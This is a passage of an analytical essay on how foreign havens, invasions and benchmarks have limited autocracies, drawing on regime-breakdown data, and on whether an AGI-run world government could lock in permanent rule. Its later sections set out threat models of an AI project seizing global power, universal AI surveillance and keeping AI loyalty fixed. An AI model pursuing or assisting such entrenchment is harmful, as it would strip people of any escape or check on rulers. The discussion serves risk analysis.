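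Other methods work without the host's help. A government can cancel an exile's passport, which may leave her unable to travel or renew a visa. It can threaten or arrest her relatives, as the French authorities did when they arrested Pierre Bayle's brother in 1685. It can also use spyware to read her messages. The Congressional Research Service cites an American intelligence estimate that at least 74 countries bought commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023. Some of them may not have used it on exiles.

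Freedom House doesn't count threats, spyware or cancelled passports as individual cases, and it thinks even the physical incidents it records are probably a small fraction of the total. A low count can also be misleading, because a government that has already frightened its exiles into silence has little reason to kidnap them.

Some exiles fall silent. The sociologist Dana Moss interviewed Libyan and Syrian activists in the United States and Britain and found that before 2011 many had kept quiet in public because they feared informers and reprisals against their families. Many began to speak openly during the 2011 uprisings, some of them after their relatives had fled, joined the revolt or been killed. A safe country seems to be of limited use to people whose families remain within the government's reach. Other exiles become bolder once they leave. DeSisto and Nugent cite research showing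 that Venezuelan activists called for foreign intervention more often after going into exile, and that Egyptian exiles used social media to spread criticism of their government.

We can't learn from these records what would happen if every haven disappeared, because an exile needs only one country that will take her in. When Khomeini had to leave Iraq, he went to France. In 2025 Interpol issued Red Notices against two Salvadoran human rights lawyers living in Spain, but it later withdrew them, and Spain granted both lawyers asylum in 2026. Closing the last haven might therefore weaken exile politics more than closing a hundred others.

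## Counts of how autocracies have ended

Dictators who lose power against their will usually lose it to people in their own government. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) examined the 316 authoritarian leaders who held office between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by irregular means, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of them fell.

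| How they lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed them | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts any removal by insiders as a coup, even if no soldiers took part, so the 205 coups include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Insiders removed about thirteen dictators for every one removed by foreigners. Coups are still by far the most common ending if we exclude leaders who lasted less than a year. These counts are the strongest statistical evidence that outsiders matter much less than Bostrom and Caplan suppose.

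### Leaders and regimes

A coup may change who is in charge without changing much else. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, therefore count regimes separately from leaders. They define a regime by the rules, written or not, that determine what group the leaders come from and who can influence their decisions. By this definition, Iran has had two regimes since 1925. The first lasted through two shahs until clerics took over in 1979 and founded the second, which continued when Ali Khamenei succeeded Khomeini ten years later.

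Their data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. Only about 45 per cent of changes of leader ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. Like the murders of Roman emperors, many of the coups Svolik counted therefore did little for the people living under the regime.

How long a regime lasts depends heavily on its internal organisation. About 2 per cent of monarchies ended in any given year, compared with about 13 per cent of military regimes. If those rates stayed constant, a monarchy would last 50 years on average and a military regime less than eight, although both kinds had foreign rivals.

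### What removing invasion would change

A regime's hazard is the chance that it ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. If every autocracy had a constant hazard of 5 per cent, half would end within about 14 years, which matches the median in the data of Geddes and colleagues. The average lifespan would be one divided by the hazard (1 ÷ 0.05), or 20 years. It is longer than the median because a few regimes would last a very long time.

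Suppose also that foreign intervention accounts for one twentieth of the hazard, which is roughly its share in Svolik's table. He counted leaders, so applying his figure to regimes is an assumption. Removing foreign intervention would then lower the hazard from 5 to 4.75 per cent and raise a regime's expected life from 20 years to about 21.

### Outside causes behind internal endings

Svolik's categories describe who removed a leader, which may differ from why he fell. In June 1982 Argentina's forces in the Falkland Islands surrendered to Britain, and within days General Leopoldo Galtieri's fellow officers forced him out of the presidency. An elected president replaced the military government the following year. By Svolik's definition, insiders removed Galtieri, but they would probably have kept him if he had won the war.

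Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller (1992) argue in *War and the Fate of Regimes* that people hold governments responsible for the results of their foreign policies, so an international war can lead to violent regime change from within. Miller (2021) finds in *Shock to the System* that more than nine in ten transitions to democracy since 1800 followed either a major violent shock or an established ruling party's decision that it could win fair elections. Miller's shocks include coups, civil wars and assassinations as well as defeat in war and the withdrawal of an autocratic great power, so we can't attribute all of them to outsiders.

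Some cases are hard to classify even when the foreign role is well known. Svolik writes that a popular uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi of Libya in 2011, although NATO aircraft had bombed his forces for seven months. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, treat the CIA-backed coup of 1953 in Iran as the end of a regime. Geddes and colleagues do not, because they count the shahs' monarchy as a single regime from 1925 to 1979.

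Reforms by sitting rulers raise the same difficulty. In *Regime Transitions Revisited*, Djuve (2021) argues that rulers who change their own regimes are often reacting to a threat. A label such as "guided liberalisation" doesn't show whether that threat came from, say, a foreign power or a crowd in the capital. The frequency of coups also seems to depend partly on foreigners. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think that changes in Western priorities after the Cold War almost certainly helped to reduce the share of leaders who fell to coups.

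The counts also depend on their starting date. Svolik and Geddes begin in 1946, so they leave out the war in which foreign armies destroyed the governments of Nazi Germany and imperial Japan. Djuve and colleagues go back to 1789 and cover more than 1,900 regimes. In their data, wars between states and foreign interventions each ended more regimes than popular uprisings did. The data include democracies and colonies, so they don't show what share of autocracies ended in these ways, but they suggest that conquest was unusually rare in the decades after 1945.

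### Great-power shocks and waves of regime change

Outside influence should be easiest to see when many regimes fall at once. In *Aftershocks* (2017), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that the sudden rise or decline of a great power sets off a wave of regime changes in other countries (discussed in Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*, 2019). A rising power may impose its own type of government by force or encourage it with aid and trade. Other countries may also copy a power that seems to be succeeding. Democracy spread after the First World War mainly because people admired the American example, while the Soviet Union imposed communism on Eastern Europe after the Second World War largely by force. These waves don't always favour freedom. In the 1930s, Germany's recovery from the Depression made fascism attractive.

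The fall of communism gives some idea of how large the effect can be. Geddes and colleagues report that sixteen countries had communist regimes in 1988 and that only five of those regimes survived the next few years. At an ordinary hazard of 5 per cent a year, about three of the sixteen would have ended within four years, but eleven did. Excluding the Soviet Union, whose decline was the shock, about seven more regimes ended than we would expect, and none of them fell to a foreign invasion.

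We can make a rough estimate for a whole century in the same way. According to Djuve and colleagues, 1 to 5 per cent of regimes broke down each year between 1880 and the First World War, but the annual rate was close to 20 per cent just after each world war. If ten years in a century follow great-power shocks and have a rate of 20 per cent, and the average for the century is 5 per cent, the rate in the other ninety years must be about 3.3 per cent. Without the shocks, every year would have that lower rate, and a third of the endings would not happen.

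The table shows how much this share matters. It assumes that the hazard is constant and that removing outsiders doesn't affect the other causes.

| Share of the hazard due to outsiders | Hazard without them | Expected life | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20 years | 0.6% |
| One twentieth | 4.75% | 21 years | 0.8% |
| One third | 3.3% | 30 years | 3% |
| Half | 2.5% | 40 years | 8% |
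| Nine tenths | 0.5% | 200 years | 61% |

The estimate of one third could easily be wrong in either direction. It leaves out the steady outside pressure in ordinary years, such as sanctions, emigration and news from abroad, so it may be too low. But it may be too high because it counts every extra ending after a great-power shock as caused by outsiders, and the same wars and depressions could have brought down some governments in a world with no great powers. I also chose the figure of ten years, and with five such years the share would fall to about a sixth.

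The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Kyle Lascurettes, a reviewer in the roundtable, points out that by a common measure of national power, the steepest Soviet decline came between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments in Eastern Europe had begun to fall. Their fall may have caused much of the decline. Gunitsky replies that he is willing to accept that Soviet reforms caused the shock, since his book is about the shock's effects on other countries.

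Great powers also keep autocracies in power. Soviet troops protected the governments of Eastern Europe for decades, and both superpowers supported friendly dictators during the Cold War. Some of what looks like outside pressure in 1989 was the end of this protection. A world government could not lose the support of a foreign patron, but it also could not rely on one to rescue it from a revolt.

Some waves might still occur within a world state. In *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective* (2018), Gunitsky sorts thirteen waves partly by whether they began with a change among the great powers or spread through links between countries. The revolutions of 1848 spread from one capital to the next, and Djuve and colleagues find that about 20 per cent of the world's regimes broke down that year. Unrest could spread between the provinces of a single state in much the same way, but all the rebels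 would face the same central government and army.

### When foreigners impose the change

Foreign powers can end a regime without leaving a better or more stable one in its place. The political scientist Alexander Downes reports, in an essay excerpted as Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*, that more than 40 per cent of states where foreigners imposed a change of regime had a civil war within ten years. In 1919, a Romanian invasion removed Hungary's communist government, and its successor killed about 5,000 people it accused of being communists or their supporters.

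Countries that attract foreign invasions are often unstable already, so the invasions may not have caused all of these wars. Some invasions have also succeeded. The Cato Institute (2020), an American think tank sceptical of such operations, gives the usual examples as Germany and Japan after the Second World War, Grenada and Panama. Geddes and colleagues find that fewer than one in five autocracies that fell to any kind of force became democracies, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. But democracy may already have been more likely in countries whose rulers were willing to negotiate.

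These results make the loss of foreign intervention seem less serious. If half of all invasions that end an autocracy lead only to another autocracy or a civil war, a count of fallen regimes overstates how many real escapes people would lose if invasions stopped.

### Syria, Venezuela and Iran

Svolik begins his book by asking what threats Bashar al-Assad should have expected when he became president of Syria in 2000. Going by the count, the main threat was his own colleagues. Instead, rebels took Damascus in December 2024 after an offensive of less than two weeks. This ended the regime as well as Assad's rule, and under the rules of Geddes and colleagues, the regime ended on the date the capital fell to insurgents. But a category such as "insurgency" leaves out the role of Assad's foreign backers. Russia and Iran had kept him in power for years. By 2024 Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel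 had badly weakened Iran's Lebanese ally, Hezbollah, whose fighters had helped to save him earlier.

Venezuela is almost the reverse case. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over with the support of the same ruling party and army. Because she came from his inner circle, the regime survived by Geddes and colleagues' definition. Her government began releasing political prisoners within days, under heavy American pressure. Outsiders can evidently change how a regime behaves without ending it, and counts of endings don't include such changes.

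In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran without changing either its leader or its regime. They attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Ali Khamenei, who had been supreme leader since 1989. In March senior clerics chose his son Mojtaba to replace him under the existing constitution, so the regime survived the change of leader. Having a body of clerics whose job was to choose the next leader probably helped it do so. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, find that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis when he has concentrated power in his own hands.

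### Rulers whom insiders can't remove

The counts show that autocracies often fall without a foreign invasion, and that a dictator's colleagues are usually the greatest danger to him personally. But a bad singleton would resemble some dictatorships much more than others. Svolik distinguishes rulers whose allies can still threaten them from "established autocrats", who have gathered so much power that their allies no longer can. Established autocrats usually lose power for some other reason. His examples are Saddam Hussein, whom a foreign army overthrew; Qaddafi; and Stalin, who died of a stroke. *Military Rule* (2014) similarly reports that military strongmen fall to insurgencies, uprisings or invasions more often than other dictators do.

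Foreign threats matter more to a regime that has few internal ones. In the earlier example, the hazard of 5 per cent consisted of 4.75 points from internal causes and 0.25 from foreign intervention, so removing foreign intervention would extend the dictatorship's expected life by only about a year. If the ruler cut the internal part to 0.25 points as well, his regime could expect to last 200 years, and removing foreign intervention would extend that to 400.

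Removing outsiders could also change the risk of a regime falling from within. Governments keep armies partly to fight foreign enemies, and those armies can carry out coups. A world government could get by with fewer soldiers and so might face fewer coups. But its senior officials might quarrel more openly without a foreign enemy to unite against. We can't tell from these data which effect would be larger, because all 280 regimes shared the world with other states.

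## Whether an AI world order would leave any outside

No government has ever been able to subdue all the others, but artificial general intelligence (AGI) might change that. AGI is AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Whoever built it first might become strong enough to rule everyone else, though it is less clear how much, if anything, would remain outside their rule.

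### From the first AGI project to a world government

*AGI and World Government* (2026), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes how the first organisation to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without necessarily intending to. Its builders would have to decide whose wishes the AI should follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AI then built a series of ever better AIs, the project could soon have a superintelligence, far more capable than any human. The project might then automate nearly the whole economy, raise its own army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building a superintelligence.

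Whether this happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much the project needs from outsiders. Nobody knows these things yet. If progress runs into bottlenecks, competitors may soon catch up and existing governments may cope. MacAskill and Hadshar list this as another possible outcome.

Who runs the project also matters. A private company is the least likely to rule the world, because its government has an army and can take the company over. A government running its own project has no authority above it, but other countries could still threaten to go to war or withhold parts for making computer chips unless they got a copy of the AI. These threats would be weaker against an alliance that included the whole chip supply chain.

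If the project is going to become a world government, MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer an alliance of democracies to run it, since its members could stop one another from turning it into an autocracy. But this would weaken the checks outside the project, because the countries best placed to resist it would have joined it. If the alliance later abused its power, few states strong enough to put pressure on it would remain outside.

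Whoever leads in AI would also have to use that lead to stop rivals. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. But stopping it might have required another world war, and a superintelligence might give its owners much easier ways to stop a rival.

### How close rivals are now

No AI developer has visibly pulled far ahead of the rest so far. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took open models, which anyone can download and run, and counted the days since a publicly available closed model, which its owner keeps on its own computers, first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when it became available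 to download a month earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

Other measures put the followers further back. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index of capabilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills, which matter more in a struggle between states. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions developers can't see.

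All of these comparisons leave out companies' unreleased models. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some staff don't think their employers' newest models should be released. Patel (2026) predicts in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the gap between secret and public models will grow, because preparing a model for the public takes work that a competing company would rather put into building the next one.

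A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much stronger the leader is. If what AI can accomplish doubles every year, a developer three months behind has AI about 84 per cent as capable as the leader's. If it doubles every month, that developer's AI is only an eighth as capable. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of that year, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects such growth to turn even a small lead into a decisive one.

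So far, though, faster progress at the top hasn't left public followers further behind in time. Kimi was 64 days behind at release, while the other flagship models Raschka lists were 71 to 175 days behind. Followers can use AI to speed up their research too. This may become harder if the leaders stop releasing their best models, because followers would have less to study and copy. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, could put Chinese developers up to nine months behind.

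The present gap is therefore good evidence against a decisive lead among public models in 2026, but weak evidence about one in, say, 2028. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open model, nobody can take it back. But exiles with a copy of Kimi would still need data centres to do much with it, and those are hard to hide.

### Degrees of closure

A decisive lead could produce several kinds of world order, and some of them would leave more outside checks than others.

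| World order | Military competition | Emigration | Havens | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | None | None | None | None, though provinces may differ |
| One dominant state and many weak ones | None for the dominant state | Among the weak states | Only where the dominant state allows them | Some |
| A few powers bound by AI-enforced treaties | None between them | Depends on the treaty | Depends on the treaty | Probably survive |
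| Many states that nobody can conquer | Very little | Survives if other states let people in | Survive and become safer | Survive |

A dominant state might let other countries keep their own governments. People could then leave a badly run country for a better one, which might restrain those countries' rulers. It would do much less to restrain the dominant state, whose critics would be like Romans who fled to kings who depended on Rome. Hungary's open border helped East Germans in 1989 only because Austria, on the other side, lay outside the Soviet bloc.

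The dominant state might also put an end to embarrassing comparisons, since a territory inside an empire can serve as a benchmark only as long as the empire's rulers tolerate it. In 1968 the communist government of Czechoslovakia relaxed censorship and promised "socialism with a human face". The Soviet Union invaded that August. Its leaders feared that people in neighbouring communist countries would want the same reforms.

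Several powers might instead bind themselves with treaties that AI enforced. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build all their military and police AIs to obey a treaty, and that each could check this by examining the other's systems. Both might want such a treaty because it would save them from war. It would end military competition between them, but the fate of emigrants and exiles would depend on its terms. It could guarantee everyone the right to leave more firmly than any constitution does today. It could also require each country to return the other's fugitives. Governments already return fugitives to one another, but unevenly, and an exile can survive if one official chooses not to act. Rulers who feared their own exiles would have a common interest in a treaty that left officials no such choice. If the treaty covered the whole world in enough detail, it might amount to a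 singleton in Bostrom's sense, though nobody would be in charge.

In the last kind of order, defending territory is so much easier than attacking it that no state can conquer another. Strategists call this defence-dominance. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways around them. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could make the advantage permanent, in which case whoever held territory at the time might keep it indefinitely.

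A defence-dominant world would have many states instead of a singleton, but some of its people could be just as trapped. In 1979 Vietnamese troops drove the Khmer Rouge out of Phnom Penh and Tanzanian troops drove Idi Amin out of Kampala. Neither invasion could have succeeded in such a world. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler who no longer feared conquest could also go back to blocking any progress that threatened him at home. But a small country could shelter his opponents without fearing his army, so the people who gained most would be those who managed to get out.

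### Space and aliens

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman expect a dominant institution run on AI to stop people from leaving for space, because settlers who escaped could build a civilisation that eventually threatened it. The institution might do so by watching launches. It could also send out its own settlers first, and once it controlled every resource within reach, a few runaways would hardly matter.

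The institution might have to act quickly to prevent escapes. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond it, would take only as much energy as the sun emits in minutes or hours. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. If star systems are also very easy to defend, a single successful escape might put a rebel colony permanently outside the world order, because defence-dominance would protect the colony as well as it would protect a tyrant.

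Even so, the colony would do little for the people left behind. These spacecraft would carry machines, so nobody could emigrate in one, except perhaps a digital mind. The nearest star beyond the sun is more than four light years away, and a larger ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take over forty years to get there. News from the colony could arrive by radio in about four years, if the government at home didn't jam it. So a colony might survive as a benchmark, or much later as a military rival, without ever being much use as a haven.

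Alien civilisations are the only outsiders that Finnveden and colleagues don't expect a dominant institution to be able to control, since aliens might be stronger. But the best models they know of suggest that humans won't see another civilisation for billions of years, even on assumptions that favour aliens. A bad world order could therefore last for millions of years before any arrived. There is also no reason to expect aliens to treat its subjects better than it had.

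### Records and simulations

People with no foreign country to compare with their own could still compare the present with the past. Rulers have feared this comparison too. When Li Si proposed burning the classics, he complained that scholars were using the past to discredit the present. According to Sima Qian, he wanted to execute those who did so, along with their families.

Historical records are a poor substitute for a neighbouring state, because they can't show what another government would do with today's technology. Suppose a world dictatorship cures cancer and triples everyone's income. Compared with 2026 it looks like a great success, even if a freer government would have raised incomes tenfold. The comparison with West Germany embarrassed East Germany's rulers because the two countries had the same language, the same history up to 1945 and the same inventions. Compared with the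 past, a government that allows any progress at all will look better every year.

A computer simulation could in theory supply the missing comparison. A world government might model a society with other laws, find that its people were richer or happier, and learn from the result, much as Soviet planners learned from foreign prices. But somebody has to choose the assumptions, and a ruler who disliked the result could blame those assumptions. His subjects would have no better reason to trust a result that favored him, and they could not question the simulated people as East Germans questioned visiting relatives. Like simulations, novels and utopias can make people want a different society without showing that it would work.

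A world government run on AI might not bother to suppress any of this. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that censorship would be much less necessary once loyal AI systems did all the essential work, because people could think what they liked without threatening the government. Finnveden and colleagues consider it conceivable but unlikely that the AI systems' own loyalty would depend on never encountering certain arguments. If it did, the government would face a version of Caplan's dilemma, with its AI systems in place of the diplomats and scientists who had seen too much of the West. It could then deny those systems access to the archives while keeping them open to the public.

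### Rulers who need fewer people

Exit could also stop restraining rulers while many states still exist. The threat to leave restrains a ruler only if he needs the people who might go. Clark and colleagues' game represents this need as L. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that AGI and humanoid robots would end the mutual dependence between capital owners and workers. A country's output, inventions and military strength would no longer depend on its population. Elites would then have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income for people replaced by machines.

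In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a broader version of this worry, which they called gradual disempowerment. They argued that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation, so humans could gradually lose their influence as AI took over those roles, without a coup or robot uprising. On this view, a government could stop responding to its people long before anyone ruled the world.

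Even if rival states survived, competition between them might no longer benefit their subjects. Hui argues that war made the rulers of ancient China bargain with the peasants they needed as soldiers. A ruler with robot soldiers would still fear his neighbours, but he would respond by building more chip factories and power stations. Rivalry might even lead him to spend less on hospitals so that he could buy more drones.

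Emigrants might also find it harder to get into another country. Countries accept foreigners partly because they want their labour, and a country with plenty of AI would want it less. In the game, L and E would fall together. Someone who did find a country willing to take her would still be better off, but the ruler would lose nothing when she left and might gain her property.

Strikes would become weaker for the same reason. Finnveden and colleagues point out that refusing to work for an institution run by loyal AI would not seriously harm it, so people would have to attack it. This undercuts the hope, which Schoppa's account supports, that people who can't leave will organise instead.

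Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. He contrasts it with the milder view of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who wrote in 2023 that AI would probably lower many people's wages without creating "a completely workless future". They based this on their belief that AI had limited potential, and it has since advanced quickly. Even so, rulers still need workers for now. Patel wrote in December 2026 that, as far as the data could show, AI had not yet automated any white-collar job from end to end, though he thought this was probably only a year or two away.

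Rulers may also have reasons to treat people well besides needing their labour. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, jobs and benefits, although most of his revenue came from oil. He presumably feared an uprising, which a ruler with robot soldiers would have less reason to fear. But generosity could also become very cheap. If AI made a country a hundred times richer, its government could double everyone's present income with 2 per cent of output. Voters could insist on that even if they had no jobs, as long as elections still decided who controlled the AI.

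For a while, the departure of a few people might matter more than ever. A state that depends on AI needs people who can design its chips and build the machines that make them, and other countries would welcome those people. A ruler might work hard to keep several thousand engineers happy while ignoring everyone else who wanted to leave. Even the engineers would lose this leverage once AI could do their jobs as well and as cheaply, which is part of what AGI means.

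## Whether rule without outsiders would be permanent

A world government would face no threat from outsiders, but its own officials, people or mistakes could still bring it down. Anyone who expects it to last for ever has to explain what would remove these internal dangers. The usual answer is AGI, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most detailed version in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but they don't predict that anyone will build such an institution.

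They call a feature of the long-term future locked in once it has become very unlikely to turn out any other way. Human extinction is one example. A feature can be locked in even if somebody has the power to change it, as when a dictator could free his subjects but almost certainly never will.

### How AGI could remove the internal causes of change

Finnveden and colleagues begin by listing the reasons why governments have been unstable so far. The first is foreign intervention, which includes invasions, such as the one that ended the Aztec empire after about a century, and milder influences, such as the Western prosperity that demoralised Soviet officials. A unified world would have neither. The other causes are mostly internal: rulers grow old and die, new technology favours new values, and subjects or officials rebel.

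Rebels often need soldiers and police to join them or stand aside. Loyal AI systems would do neither, so rebels would have to defeat a force that could easily outnumber them. In the extreme case, the government could assign an AI to watch each person constantly. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people for a year would cost about $700 trillion, some seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has fallen at least sixfold per decade, and two more decades at that rate would reduce the cost to below $20 trillion. AGI would probably also make the world much richer, and Finnveden and colleagues think that far less surveillance would be enough.

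Death would be less of a check on such rule, because AI systems don't age and can run from copies stored all over the world. Medicine might also keep a human ruler alive, but ending ageing alone might change little. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because something else would soon remove him.

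New inventions have sometimes changed values by spreading ideas, as printing spread Protestantism. They have also favoured societies with particular values. A government that already controlled nearly all wealth and weapons could probably survive new inventions, because few would give a small faction enough of an advantage to overtake it. It could also ban any invention it considered a threat.

### Keeping a goal unchanged

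This depends on AI systems that still want what the founders wanted. Written laws are a poor record of that, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead, either copies of human brains or AI systems that have spent a long time learning what the founders meant. Computers can preserve such a record almost perfectly by keeping several copies and, wherever they differ, using the version that most of them share. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of an error in a particular place, and the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong there about 0.03 per cent of the time with three copies and about 0.001 per cent with five.

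An AI might still stop acting on a perfectly preserved goal, because running a government requires it to learn about a changing world, and what it learns might change its aims. To guard against this, the government could run an unchanged copy of the original AI whenever a hard question came up and ask it to decide. It could also brief several copies differently and compare their answers, to check that the decision didn't depend on the briefing. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares consulting the original AI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what they meant by the American constitution.

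The government could also reset its ordinary AI workers often and test them in simulated crises. As a last resort, it could stop all philosophy and technical progress so that no new idea or technology could turn the AIs against their original aims.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that AGI could preserve complex goals and that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less sure that anyone could build AI systems that would stay loyal. They know of no credible objection to this, but they can't rule out every way aims might drift. They are most confident that a society could last millions of years on Earth, since a government could manage that by allowing no progress at all. They also think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years if aliens didn't interfere, though they claim firm support only for a chance of at least 20 per cent. Apart from aliens,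 the limits they see are that usable resources would eventually run out and that a physical upheaval could affect the whole universe.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives a similar list in *Weak point in "most important century"*. He thinks technology could remove ageing, the turnover of generations, natural disasters and much of the disorder that governments can't control today. Competition between societies is the one cause of change he doesn't expect technology alone to remove, because well-run digital societies could still attack one another. If he is right, outsiders would matter more after AGI than they have before, since they might be the only serious danger a regime still faced. He adds that he is "far from confident" in this reasoning.

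Outsiders don't guarantee change either. Guive Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that if technology stopped advancing, competition could preserve a way of life indefinitely, because the practices that won would keep winning. So a world of rival states could also stop changing, perhaps with practices that none of them had chosen.

### Power that buys more power

MacAskill expects institutions that cover the whole world to last longer than others, even without a dictator, because no competitor would press them to change. These institutions wouldn't have to be secure at the start. He imagines the leaders of a new world government who will very probably keep power for ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks someone could probably reach it already.

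Whether such leaders would keep power for ever depends on how quickly their risk of losing it falls. If the first stage of their rule lasts about ten years, each later stage is twice as long as the one before, and they have a 95 per cent chance of surviving each, they have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty, or about ten million years. But if the risk stays at 5 per cent per stage, they are certain to fall eventually. If it instead halves at each stage, from 5 per cent to 2.5 and then 1.25, they have about a 90 per cent chance of never losing power.

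Rule can therefore last a very long time without being irreversible. The people living under it would hardly notice the difference between long-lasting and irreversible rule, but irreversible rule is much harder to achieve. The leaders would have to keep finding and removing ever rarer causes of failure, without past failures to learn from in most cases.

### How much time the world would spend under tyranny

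A simple model shows how much a tyranny's chance of ending matters. Suppose a single world government is always either free or tyrannical. Each year, a free government has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny has a 5 per cent chance of ending. In the long run, the world enters and leaves tyranny equally often. If T is the share of years spent under tyranny, then 0.01 × (1 − T) = 0.05 × T, so T is one sixth, or about 17 per cent.

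| Yearly chance of escape | What this could represent | Average length of a tyranny | Long-run share of time under tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | The ordinary hazard of an autocracy | 20 years | 17% |
| 3.3% | The same without outsiders, if they caused a third of it | 30 years | 23% |
| 0.5% | The same without outsiders, if they caused nine tenths of it | 200 years | 67% |
| 0.01% | No outsiders and hardly any internal causes | 10,000 years | 99% |

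If outsiders accounted for a third of the yearly chance that a tyranny ends, the rough estimate from waves of regime change, losing them would raise the share of time spent under tyranny from 17 to 23 per cent. Even if they accounted for nine tenths, the average tyranny would end after 200 years. For that share of time to reach 99 per cent, the regime would also have to cut the remaining internal causes to a fiftieth of their old level. Losing outsiders can make tyranny last much longer, but not permanently unless the regime also suppresses everything that could end it from within.

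Every tyranny in the table can end. If escape were impossible, the world would sooner or later fall into tyranny and stay there, however long it had been free. Karnofsky worries about this asymmetry, because a society that doesn't want to lock anything in may change its mind at any time, and if it did, a few years could be enough to lock its choices in indefinitely.

The model assumes, however, that a free world never gets better at protecting itself, though the technology that could entrench a tyrant might also entrench a democracy. If a free world cut its yearly chance of falling into tyranny to 0.01 per cent, and the yearly chance of escaping tyranny were equally small, the world would still spend half its time free.

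### Published estimates

Writing on Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (80,000 Hours, 2024) quotes his conditional estimates, which are 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He therefore thinks this outcome is 250 times as likely if the world unifies as if it stays divided. But his estimate still gives a unified world a 75 per cent chance of avoiding it, either by never becoming totalitarian or by not staying so for long enough.

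His overall estimate also depends on technology. It would fall to 3 per cent if parents could cheaply screen embryos for personality and were free to choose. It would rise to 10 per cent if governments closely regulated the screening, presumably because they could select for obedience.

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, puts the chance that somebody will establish permanent rule in roughly the next century at about 0.3 per cent. It multiplies three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody will then attempt it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed. The last guess is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. Much of that resistance would come from other countries, so the estimate is of little use for judging whether a world government that already existed would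 be permanent.

The researcher David Althaus doubts that the rest of the world would resist so firmly, since autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s. He agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control most of the future, but thinks there may be more than a 1 per cent chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a significant part of it. He quotes the 80,000 Hours estimate as about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundredth of the figure the article now gives, so it is more useful to examine the assumptions behind the estimate than the number itself.

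### Decay without a replacement

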